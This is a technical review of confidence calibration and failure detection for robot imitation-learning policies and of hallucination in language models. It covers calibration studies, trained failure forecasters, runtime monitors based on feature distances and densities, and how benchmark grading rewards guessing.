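Zollo and Zemel conducted the most detailed study of stated confidence. They tested four token-based VLAs on the four LIBERO suites and two compressed versions of OpenVLA on three of the suites, with 500 trials for each of the 22 combinations. They measured confidence as the average probability of the chosen tokens before the robot's first movement. The table gives the success rate followed by the expected calibration error (ECE) for the uncompressed models.

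| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 82.8%, 0.088 | 88.0%, 0.060 | 75.8%, 0.151 | 53.2%, 0.381 |
| MolmoAct | 86.0%, 0.113 | 93.6%, 0.046 | 84.6%, 0.129 | 77.2%, 0.175 |
| NORA | 89.4%, 0.099 | 96.0%, 0.210 | 88.0%, 0.065 | 67.4%, 0.184 |
| UniVLA | 97.2%, 0.162 | 96.2%, 0.082 | 95.8%, 0.116 | 93.2%, 0.134 |

ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but the success rates give some indication of which is present. If a policy is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its success rate plus its ECE. For OpenVLA this gives 0.92, 0.94, 0.91 and 0.91, so its confidence most likely stayed just above 0.9 on every suite while its success rate ranged from 88% down to 53%. The same calculation for MolmoAct gives values between 0.95 and 0.98.

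NORA and UniVLA don't fit this pattern. Confidence can't exceed 1, so overconfidence can add no more to the ECE than the policy's failure rate. NORA failed in 4% of the Object trials, so at least 0.17 of its ECE of 0.21 came from *under*confidence. On Spatial, underconfidence contributed at least 0.134 of UniVLA's ECE of 0.162. Zollo and Zemel suggest that the difference may come from how the policies encode actions. In OpenVLA and MolmoAct, each token belongs to one dimension of movement, whereas NORA and UniVLA use compressed codes whose probabilities may be less related to success.

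Overconfidence before the first movement is therefore not universal, even among policies with the same kind of output. Raw token probabilities can still be poor forecasts of success. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast quality, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. *VLAConf* reports a score of 0.222 for OpenVLA-OFT's token probabilities before the first movement. Always forecasting 0.5 would have scored 0.25, and always forecasting 0.78, roughly the policy's success rate across rollouts, would have scored about 0.17.

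### How confidence changes during a task

Zollo and Zemel also tracked confidence through the rollout for six combinations of OpenVLA version and suite. Calibration improved sharply up to about the halfway point and then leveled off or got worse. UniVLA showed a similar pattern. A robot can't use the halfway point directly, because the length of a rollout isn't known in advance.

Late in a rollout, confidence can stay high even after an irreversible failure. Averaging the confidence over all steps so far helped separate failures from successes, and the Brier score kept improving until the end. But the averages were too high. Near the end, even the lowest-confidence group had a high average confidence, though almost none of its rollouts succeeded.

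Confidence sometimes falls early enough to warn of a failure. In one attempt to put a wine bottle on a rack, confidence dropped sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through and stayed low, and the arm eventually knocked the bottle over. But a low value can also be a false alarm. Zollo and Zemel tried setting a stopping threshold at the 10th percentile of confidence for each point in the task, and in one successful rollout confidence fell below it during the grasp.

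The errors also varied between dimensions of movement. The ECE of one dimension could be twice that of another, and some dimensions were overconfident while others were underconfident. No dimension was consistently the best or worst. One possible reason for these differences is that nearly every demonstration opens or closes the gripper, whereas large wrist rotations are rare.

### Two inexpensive corrections

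Because the dimensions differ, Zollo and Zemel recalibrate each one separately. Their method extends Platt scaling, which fits a curve from confidence to success rate using rollouts with known outcomes. If $p_d$ is the probability of the chosen token in dimension $d$, the new confidence is

$$\tilde c = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{d=1}^{7}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_d p_d+\beta_d)}}$$

where $\alpha_d$ and $\beta_d$ are fitted for each dimension. With a fifth of the trials for fitting and the rest for testing, this consistently gave a lower ECE than a single curve for all dimensions, by almost 20% in some cases. It doesn't change the robot's actions.

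Their other correction is a prompt ensemble. A language model wrote 20 rephrasings of each instruction, the policy computed a confidence for each, and the average replaced the original confidence. The robot still acted on the original wording. OpenVLA's ECE fell by about 40% on Spatial and Object and by 24% on Goal. On Spatial, the only suite where they tried the ensemble with the other three policies, it helped NORA and UniVLA slightly but did not help MolmoAct.

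The rephrasings often changed the action as well as the confidence. Depending on the suite, only 10% to 43% of them led OpenVLA to exactly the same first movement, ignoring the gripper. The averaged confidence was therefore partly confidence in movements that the robot didn't make.

All these results come from simulation and measure how well confidence matches success on tasks the policies were fine-tuned on. They can't show whether confidence falls when the bottle is missing or the camera has moved, and a correction fitted on familiar rollouts may not work in those cases.

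### Forecasts trained on outcomes

Token probabilities can contain information about success even when their average doesn't show it. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why the average misleads. If demonstrators open and close an empty gripper at random while moving the arm, the policy will be unsure whether to open or close the gripper, although either action is fine for the task.

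They train a second network, $f$, to forecast success from everything observed so far, $h_t$. The obvious way is to compare every forecast with the final outcome $y$. Temporal-difference training instead compares each forecast with the next one, and only the last with the outcome:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(f(h_t)-f(h_{t+1})\big)^2+\big(f(h_T)-y\big)^2$$

Suppose the forecast is 0.8 just before a bottle slips and 0.3 just after. Training then pulls the 0.8 toward 0.3, whatever happens later in that rollout. A periodically updated copy of the network supplies the later forecast, so training moves the earlier forecast toward the later one and not the reverse.

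The table shows the AUROC of two scores for ranking failures. Both scores use only the policy's own probabilities. One is the average of those probabilities, and the other is the forecast trained by this method.

| Policy and setting | Average probability | Trained forecast |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.40 | 0.70 |
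| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.48 | 0.57 |

The left column is some of the broadest evidence that confidence doesn't drop when a policy is failing. It covers three policies and two real robots, and average probability didn't rank failures better than chance in any setting. The result depends partly on using the average, since the highest probability in each action did somewhat better for π0-FAST in simulation, at 0.63.

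The tasks in the table were new to the forecaster but not necessarily to the policy. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues took this setup from *SAFE* (2025), which trains a failure detector on some tasks and tests it on others. A high score on "unseen" tasks therefore doesn't show that the forecast works when the task is also new to the policy.

Godwin changed the policy instead of adding a forecaster. The method pairs moments from successful and failed attempts at the same task, and trains OpenVLA to be at least 0.2 more confident in the successful one. The AUROC of its token probabilities rose from 0.45 to 0.73, while average task success fell from 58% to 55%. A linear readout of the unmodified policy's internal values reached an AUROC of 0.64, so those values evidently contained some information about coming failures that the token probabilities did not reflect. Godwin did not test unfamiliar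 conditions either.

### Confidence measured under a real shift

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) is an early test of confidence in unfamiliar driving situations. The policies learned from an automatic driver's trips through one simulated town and were then tested on hills, roundabouts and unusually angled turns, none of which occurred in training. Two of the methods had almost perfect scores on the simulator's standard challenge, but in roundabouts one succeeded in 8% of trials and the other in 20%.

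The second of these, DIM, assigns a likelihood to any planned path, meaning how probable it is that the expert would drive it. Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes in which DIM crashed and looked at the likelihood four seconds before each crash. The likelihood gave no usable warning, because it was as high for plans that led to a crash as for others, although DIM had done very well on familiar roads.

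They also trained several copies of the network and measured how much the copies disagreed about a plan $y$ in a scene $x$:

$$u(y)=\mathrm{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $q_k$ is the likelihood from copy $k$. Suppose three copies give one plan log-likelihoods of −1, −2 and −30, and another plan −5, −6 and −7. The first copy alone would choose the first plan. The variance is about 181 for the first plan and 0.7 for the second, which shows that the first copy's high score for the first plan is unreliable. In the crash tests, this disagreement gave a useful warning. Choosing the plan whose *lowest* score across the copies was highest also raised success in roundabouts to 42%, but most trials still failed.

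This is direct evidence that a policy can be confident while failing under a shift, and it meets the requirement that the policy do well on familiar inputs. But it covers one kind of model in one simulator, and each method was judged on its own 50 crashes.

*VLAConf* reports confidence for VLAs on LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus. Its forecaster scores how well successful demonstrations cover the policy's current internal state and converts the score into a probability. For OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeded in 50% of the LIBERO-PRO rollouts and 34% of the LIBERO-Plus ones, the forecasts had an ECE of about 0.03 on each suite. That doesn't mean the policy was well calibrated under shift, because the researchers refitted the conversion for each changed suite using rollouts from that suite with known outcomes, which a robot that meets an unexpected change doesn't have.

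Even with refitting, some failures received very confident forecasts of success. On LIBERO-PRO, the forecasts for π0.5 had an excellent Brier score of 0.025 but a comparatively high negative log-likelihood of 0.31. Both scores are averages over rollouts, and a failed rollout with a forecast of 0.999 adds about 1 to the Brier total but 6.9 to the negative log-likelihood total. *VLAConf* attributes the high negative log-likelihoods to a few overconfident forecasts, mainly under rewordings and lighting changes.

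A failure forecaster can perform badly in a new setting if it isn't refitted. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained one on OpenVLA in LIBERO-10 and applied it unchanged to OpenVLA on the real WidowX arm. Its AUROC fell to 0.54. Its Brier score was 0.41, far worse than always answering 0.5, so it must often have been confidently wrong. Training a network to forecast failure doesn't by itself solve the problem, because the forecaster can also encounter inputs unlike its training data.

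### Evidence that failures are not always confident

Some policies become less certain when they fail. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes FIPER, a monitor that raises an alarm only when the observation is unfamiliar and the policy's sampled actions are unusually spread out. It caught 91% of failures. It would have missed nearly all of them if policies always failed with tightly clustered samples.

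This counts against a general claim that a policy's sampled actions agree with each other when it fails. It conflicts less with the behavioral evidence, because a policy whose samples are widely spread still executes one of them and continues. It also differs from the cup-grasping experiment, where a diffusion policy reproduced a training motion even when shown a cat or a dog. That policy had one demonstration for each cup position, and samples from policies trained on more varied data may spread out more.

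In the same study, the robot still succeeded from some unfamiliar observations, and Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT lost less than 5 points with new backgrounds. Confidence is justified in such cases. A policy whose confidence dropped at every visible change would often be underconfident, so confidence on a new background is evidence of a fault only if the success rate also falls.

Failures can also be regular without being confident. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports tests in which a real robot failed 11 of 19 attempts at a task with a stove, and all 11 failures happened on the lid. The robot failed 14 of 22 attempts at a task with cups, and all 14 failures came from one arrangement of the objects. Random mistakes would be unlikely to cluster this way, but the counts don't show how certain the policy was. A difficult arrangement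 could produce the same confident mistake every time, or widely spread actions that nearly always fail.

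## The same failure in language models trained on human answers

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. Pretraining fits it to a huge collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning then fits it to questions paired with good answers, many of them written by people. This stage is behavior cloning. The observation is the question plus whatever the model has already written, the action is the next token, and the loss is again the negative log-likelihood. Every token the model writes becomes part of its next input, so each answer it writes is a rollout.

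The person who wrote a training answer often had information that the model lacks. Suppose a question is about an obscure painter and the answer begins "She was born in Leeds in 1931." If the pretraining text barely mentioned her, the model has nothing that connects her name to Leeds or 1931. It can still lower its loss by learning to answer such questions with a town and a year, stated without hedging. It will then give a town and a year for another obscure painter just as confidently, even if they are wrong. Researchers call such a plausible falsehood a hallucination.

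*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) reports this failure in Llama 2 and other models of the time. Models fine-tuned on long, detailed answers sometimes started correctly and then added invented details, apparently to match the length of the training answers. Models trained on simplified versions of the same answers gave shorter responses with fewer invented details.

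The comparison with behavior cloning holds only partly, because developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning. In this training, the model writes its own answers, and a reward determines which kinds become more likely. The model therefore trains on its own output, which a cloned policy never does, and it can learn to abstain if the reward favors abstaining.

### Copying the answers to unfamiliar questions

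Neural networks often drift toward a constant guess on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that a fine-tuned language model drifts toward a more specific one, the best constant guess for the *unfamiliar* part of its fine-tuning data:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \ell(P, s_i)$$

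Here $s_i$ is the training signal for example $i$, such as a target answer. On familiar examples, the pretrained model already links the question to the answer, so fine-tuning can build on that link. On unfamiliar examples, fine-tuning has little to build on, so the easiest way to lower the loss is to learn what kind of answer such questions get.

Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with TriviaQA, which has short factual questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. To measure how unfamiliar each question was, they gave the pretrained model a few solved examples followed by the question. For TriviaQA, they sampled 12 answers and counted the wrong ones. For MMLU, they used the negative log-likelihood of the right letter.

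Two models were fine-tuned on MMLU questions. The first model's target letters were evenly spread, while the second's targets for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second's approached 50% for B and 50% for C, whatever the right answer was. On questions it could not answer, the second model's top probability was therefore about twice the first's, but it would still be correct only a quarter of the time if the right letters are evenly spread.

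For TriviaQA there were three training sets:

- Every question had its correct answer. The model gave more and more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar.
- Unfamiliar questions had "I don't know" as their answer. The model increasingly answered "I don't know" instead.
- The same number of "I don't know" labels appeared without regard to familiarity. The model's tendency to abstain did not depend on how familiar the question was.

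The third set shows that examples of abstaining are not enough. They have to be attached to questions that the model can't answer.

Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. A correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3. Abstaining scored −3 in one version and 0 in the other. A random guess among four letters scores $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$ points on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. On unfamiliar questions, the model that scored −3 for abstaining moved toward random guessing, and the model that scored 0 moved toward abstaining.

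Relabeling is difficult in practice because a human writer can't easily tell which answers are beyond a particular model. The same problem affects reward models, the networks that score answers during reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on answers from GPT-3.5, a different model, and it greatly overestimated the quality of answers to unfamiliar questions. They trained another on answers from Llama 2 itself, which were mostly wrong on unfamiliar questions, so it learned to give low scores on those questions. DAgger uses the learner's own behavior in a similar way. The table shows the share of stated facts that were true after training with each reward model.

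| Training | Biographies | Book and film plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, GPT-3.5 answers | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, the model's own answers | 0.64 | 0.80 |

These results all come from one small model fine-tuned for narrow tasks. Kang and colleagues add that their account fits entirely unfamiliar questions better than partly familiar ones, which many real questions are.

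### Why pretraining produces errors

Some of a language model's tendency to answer wrongly arises before fine-tuning. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining leads to errors even when every training statement is true.

Their proof turns the language model into a classifier. Take a test made up half of valid statements from the training distribution and half of randomly chosen errors. Count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Then

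$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

where $|V|$ is the number of valid statements and $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to make small. A model that misclassifies 10% of the test will therefore write errors nearly 20% of the time, provided that the last two terms are small. Spelling follows patterns that a classifier can learn, so spelling errors are rare. Birthdays follow no pattern, and each person has 364 wrong ones.

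For arbitrary facts like birthdays, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, $sr$, gives a more concrete bound. Facts seen once indicate how many others the data missed altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. With $N$ training examples, and with 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{\min|E|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

If $sr$ is 20% and $N$ is 100 million, a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. Including "I don't know" in the training text doesn't remove the bound, because a calibrated model gives that answer only about as often as it appears in the text.

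The theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A model that always abstains makes no errors, though it is badly calibrated to its training text. Later training can move a model toward abstaining, so something else must explain why confident errors persist.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade their models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right expects 0.2 points from a guess and 0 from abstaining, so guessing always pays. If each error costs 3 points, the same guess is worth $0.2 - 0.8 \times 3 = -2.2$. In general, with a penalty of $L$ and a probability $p$ of being right, guessing pays only if

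$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 3, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the other gave only partial credit.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the argument, includes tests on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, but if each correct answer earns 1 point and each error loses 1, it scores −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5.

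In February 2026 they ran four larger models on the same questions. They also tried a simple check in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The shares in the table are calculated from the published scores with and without a 1-point penalty.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
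| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. When they did, the models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

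A newer model did not clearly improve on this. According to Live in the Future, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had a record 57% accuracy on a knowledge benchmark, but when it didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten.

The grading argument explains why developers have little reason to discourage guessing, but the SimpleQA tests don't measure how much of the guessing comes from benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 was subject to the same leaderboards as the other models, yet it abstained on a third of the questions. Kang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiment is more direct evidence that the score for abstaining matters, since changing only that score turned guesses into abstentions. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely say how much an error would harm them.

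### Errors that are not missing knowledge

Both accounts treat a hallucination mainly as a gap in what the model has learned. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that this can't be the whole explanation. They wrote descriptions that fit two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. One describes a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the choices. A model may pick Einstein because "special relativity" so often appears with his name.

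Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the models saw only the two names as options. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. On a second set of 500 everyday choices, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away, error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

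These mistakes resemble the brake-light problem, in which a policy follows a cue that usually accompanies the right action. Labeling unfamiliar questions "I don't know" would not catch them, because the facts are familiar. But the models had to choose between two answers, so the test doesn't show whether they would otherwise have abstained.

### A model's own earlier mistakes

In a long conversation or task, a model's earlier output stays in its input, including its mistakes. The two-box example showed how a model can treat its own guess as evidence. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measured a related effect, in which past errors make new ones more likely.

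Each model received a dictionary that assigned five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model got one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task takes no planning, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have about a 50% chance of getting through 69 turns.

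Accuracy per turn was in fact falling. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an early slip did not automatically spoil later scores. To separate the effect of mistakes from that of a long input, they replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, and then measured accuracy on turn 100:

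- With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than on turn 1, so length alone did some harm. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely avoided this.
- As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell further, including in those largest models.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce a likely continuation will continue an error-filled transcript with more errors. Asking the models to recheck their earlier totals did not reliably help. Showing them only the last few turns did help, but that works only when the task doesn't depend on earlier turns.

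The effect disappeared in Qwen3 thinking models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Prompting models without this training to write out their reasoning did not remove the effect.

That result covers one family of models, and the evidence on newer ones is less direct. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage (2026)* examined more than 3,100 runs by agents that included GPT-5 variants and Claude 4. It found that planning and memory failures became dominant as tasks grew longer, but it did not vary the errors in the agents' histories. *Beyond the Leaderboard (2026)*, a review, reports that the evaluation group METR thinks models can complete longer tasks mainly because they are more reliable and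 recover better from errors. This suggests that newer models are less easily derailed by their own mistakes.

Smaller models still do worse when they can see their own replies. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) gave models 48 math problems piece by piece, with and without their earlier replies in the input. Keeping the replies lowered the final success rate from 90% to 69% for GPT-4o-mini and from 35% to 6% for Mistral-7B. The inputs also differed in length, so the content of the replies may not account for the whole drop.

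In a second experiment, Şenol had three models keep track of changing quantities, such as warehouse stock, over 100 turns. When the whole conversation stayed in the input, the share of correct answers fell from roughly 60% to 10% by about turn 20, although the questions got no harder. Replacing the history with a correct summary of the current quantities kept that share more than 50 percentage points higher. Repeated answers to the same question still agreed much more than their accuracy would suggest, and the wording of their reasoning became more alike. In GPT-4o-mini, the only model for which Şenol had complete repeated samples, agreement among samples did not reliably show when the answers had become wrong.

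## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from the policy's internal representation

A policy may give similar outputs on familiar and unfamiliar inputs even when the network's internal features differ. Many runtime monitors, programs that watch a running policy and raise an alarm when failure seems likely, look for that difference. Before deployment, the designer runs the policy over its training demonstrations and stores the features, or a summary of them. During a rollout, the monitor measures the distance between each new observation's features and the stored ones. The lookup-table policy for grasping cups raised alarms in a similar way.

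Such a monitor needs no examples of failure and doesn't change the policy's actions. But it measures how unfamiliar an input is, not how likely the robot is to fail.

### Measures of distance

The Mahalanobis distance compares a feature vector $f$ with the average $\mu$ of the training features, allowing for how much each feature normally varies:

$$d^2 = (f-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training features. Suppose two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. A deviation of 5 adds 25 to $d^2$ in the first feature but only 0.25 in the second.

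Comparing each input with a single average of the demonstrations can mislead. Suppose one feature tracks a cup's position, and the cup started at −3 in half the demonstrations and at +3 in the other half. The average is 0, so a cup starting in the middle of the table has a distance of 0 and looks more typical than the starting positions in the demonstrations.

Random network distillation uses two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to reproduce the first network's output on the demonstrations. The score for an input is the squared difference between their outputs. It tends to be larger on inputs outside the demonstrations because the second network wasn't trained on them. A policy is unreliable on such inputs for the same reason, so a high score serves as a warning.

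A density model estimates how probable an observation is among the demonstrations. One way to build it is to train a flow that turns observations into random noise, the reverse of a flow policy, which turns noise into actions. Familiar observations should turn into typical noise. An observation that turns into an unusually large noise vector $z$ is probably unfamiliar, so $\|z\|^2$ can serve as the score.

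A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from examples, on the assumption that similar inputs have similar outputs. Its variance measures how uncertain the prediction is. This variance depends on where the example inputs lie but not on their outputs, so a monitor can compute it without labels. For a new feature vector $z$ and stored vectors $Z$, it is

$$u(z) = 1 - k(z,Z)\,(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z,z), \qquad k(z,z')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z-z'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

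The function $k$ measures similarity, from 1 for identical vectors down to 0 for very different ones. $K$ holds the similarities among the stored vectors, $\ell$ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that allows for noise. With a single stored vector at distance $r$, the formula becomes

$$u = 1-\frac{e^{-r^2/\ell^2}}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\ell=1$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the variance is 0.01 at the stored vector, 0.64 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. In the cup example it would be about 0.9998 in the middle of the table, because no stored vector is nearby. Far from the data, the variance approaches 1 however many demonstrations there are, unlike the variance of Pignat and Calinon's single-Gaussian policy.

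### Comparing scores without failure data

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compared nine scores in a monitor called FAIL-Detect. None of the scores was trained on failed rollouts. They included random network distillation, two flow densities, the distance to the nearest cluster of training features, and STAC, which checks whether a policy's successive plans agree. For every score except STAC, the researchers applied conformal prediction, a method for limiting false alarms, to successful rollouts to set a separate alarm threshold for each moment of the task.

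The simulated tasks were picking up a can, fitting a square nut onto a peg, passing an object between two arms and hanging up a tool. To create an unfamiliar condition, the researchers raised the camera by 10 centimeters partway through. They also had a pair of real robot arms fold a towel and clean up a spill. The unfamiliar condition for folding was a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it. For the spill, it was a green towel, since the demonstrations had included only white and gray ones.

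Xu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. An alarm that always sounds gets 50%. With the best-performing score in each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real arms. These figures are somewhat optimistic because a designer has to choose a score in advance.

logpZO, the $\|z\|^2$ of the flow density, was the most consistent score. It ranked among the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons and 9 of 12 real ones. Random network distillation did so in 10 simulated and 8 real comparisons, and the nearest-cluster distance in 3 and 7. logpZO took about 0.04 seconds per step to compute, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, which samples 256 plans each time. The alarms often coincided with a visible mishap, such as a nut slipping out of the gripper.

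### Finding out which input is unfamiliar

Keller and colleagues added Gaussian-process variance to SmolVLA without retraining it, in what they call a kernel-variance head. They tested two versions: the context head uses features from the vision-language part of the network, and the decoder head uses those from the part that generates actions. They compared both with velocity-field disagreement, which measures how much two separately trained policies differ.

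The heads predicted failure about as well as the two-policy ensemble. Across the ten LIBERO-10 tasks, the rank correlation between uncertainty and failure rate was 0.77 for the context head and 0.75 for both the decoder head and the ensemble. Scoring 500 starting situations took 0.8 minutes of GPU time with the context head, 8.9 with the decoder head and 38.8 with the ensemble, which also requires a second trained policy. In another test, the scores determined which 75 demonstrations to request for further training. The policy's success rate reached 65.7% with the context head, 61.9% with the ensemble and 54.7% with random requests. With only three training runs per method, the difference between the context head and the ensemble could be due to chance.

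Correlation across tasks is a weak test. Counting the demonstrations for each task gave a correlation of 0.82. At the start of the study, seven of the ten tasks had no demonstrations, so a score could do well just by separating those tasks from the other three. Within a single task, after ten rounds of added demonstrations, the AUROC for failure was only 0.61 for the decoder head, 0.57 for the context head and 0.55 for the ensemble. These values were low partly because about 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs from the same starting situation, which no score based only on the first observation can predict.

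Keller and colleagues therefore deliberately changed the inputs. They also added a separate head for each camera, the instruction and the arm's reported state. Each head reads its input before the network mixes it with the others. The table shows each head's AUROC for distinguishing changed starting observations from unchanged ones.

| Change | Outside camera | Wrist camera | Instruction | Arm state | Context head | Decoder head |
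|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in German | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Outside camera moved | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Wrist image blacked out | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Target moved 10 cm | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Reported hand position off by 3 cm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Instruction from another task | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

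An operator could use the separate heads to decide what to check, for example whether the wrist camera is blocked. In the last row, the instruction named objects that were missing from the scene. Every separate head performed at chance because the instruction and the scene were each familiar. The two whole-policy heads, however, detected the combination.

The researchers also removed the target object during a rollout, much as in the *LIBERO-PRO* test with the missing salad dressing. The context and decoder heads distinguished the next 50 steps from the same steps of an unchanged run with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.89, respectively. The features can therefore contain evidence that something is wrong even in a policy like SmolVLA, which almost always went to a moved object's original position in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

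*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) applies the Mahalanobis distance to π0.5 and to X-VLA, a smaller VLA. A flow policy's features depend on both the observation and the random starting noise, so the method always uses the same noise to compute them. It uses a separate average and covariance for each position in the action chunk, and takes the largest of the resulting distances. A second detector raises an alarm when successive chunks repeatedly give different movements for the same future moments. Together, the detectors added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each prediction.

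On six real tasks and LIBERO-Plus, the feature distance tended to give earlier but less accurate warnings than disagreement between chunks. The feature distance did better when a policy kept retrying the same action or fell back on a default motion that didn't suit the scene. The cup-grasping policy failed similarly when it replayed the wrong training motion. Seligmann and colleagues warn that their monitor can still miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores its instruction if neither its features nor its actions look unusual.

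### Merged features, misleading densities and harmless changes

A distance score can detect only the differences that the features preserve. Training favors features that help predict the expert's action, so a network may give almost identical features to two inputs if the difference between them never affected that action in the demonstrations. This is called feature collapse, and Keller and colleagues do nothing during training to prevent it.

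Summarizing the features can also hide differences. The context head uses 2,888 numbers to describe an observation, and only eight of them concern the arm. This may be why it missed the false hand position that the separate arm-state head always detected. In FAIL-Detect, learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images.

A density model can fail even when the features are good. In *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret note that flow models often give abnormal images a higher likelihood than normal ones. The geometry of high-dimensional space makes such mistakes possible. If a flow turns observations into standard Gaussian noise with 1,000 dimensions, $\|z\|^2$ is almost always between 850 and 1,150 for familiar observations. Yet the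 probability density is highest at $z=0$, where familiar observations practically never land. If the flow mapped an unfamiliar observation there, logpZO would rate it as more familiar than any observation in the demonstrations.

FIDeL, a monitor from Rolland and colleagues, uses features from a separate, general-purpose image network instead of the policy's own. It stores the average and spread of these features for each patch of the image at each moment of the demonstrations. It then searches for the moment that best matches the current image, allowing the contents of patches to shift. In ten household and industrial tasks, FIDeL identified unusual frames with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for logpZO. On a soldering task performed by a learned policy, the figures were 0.87 and 0.83.

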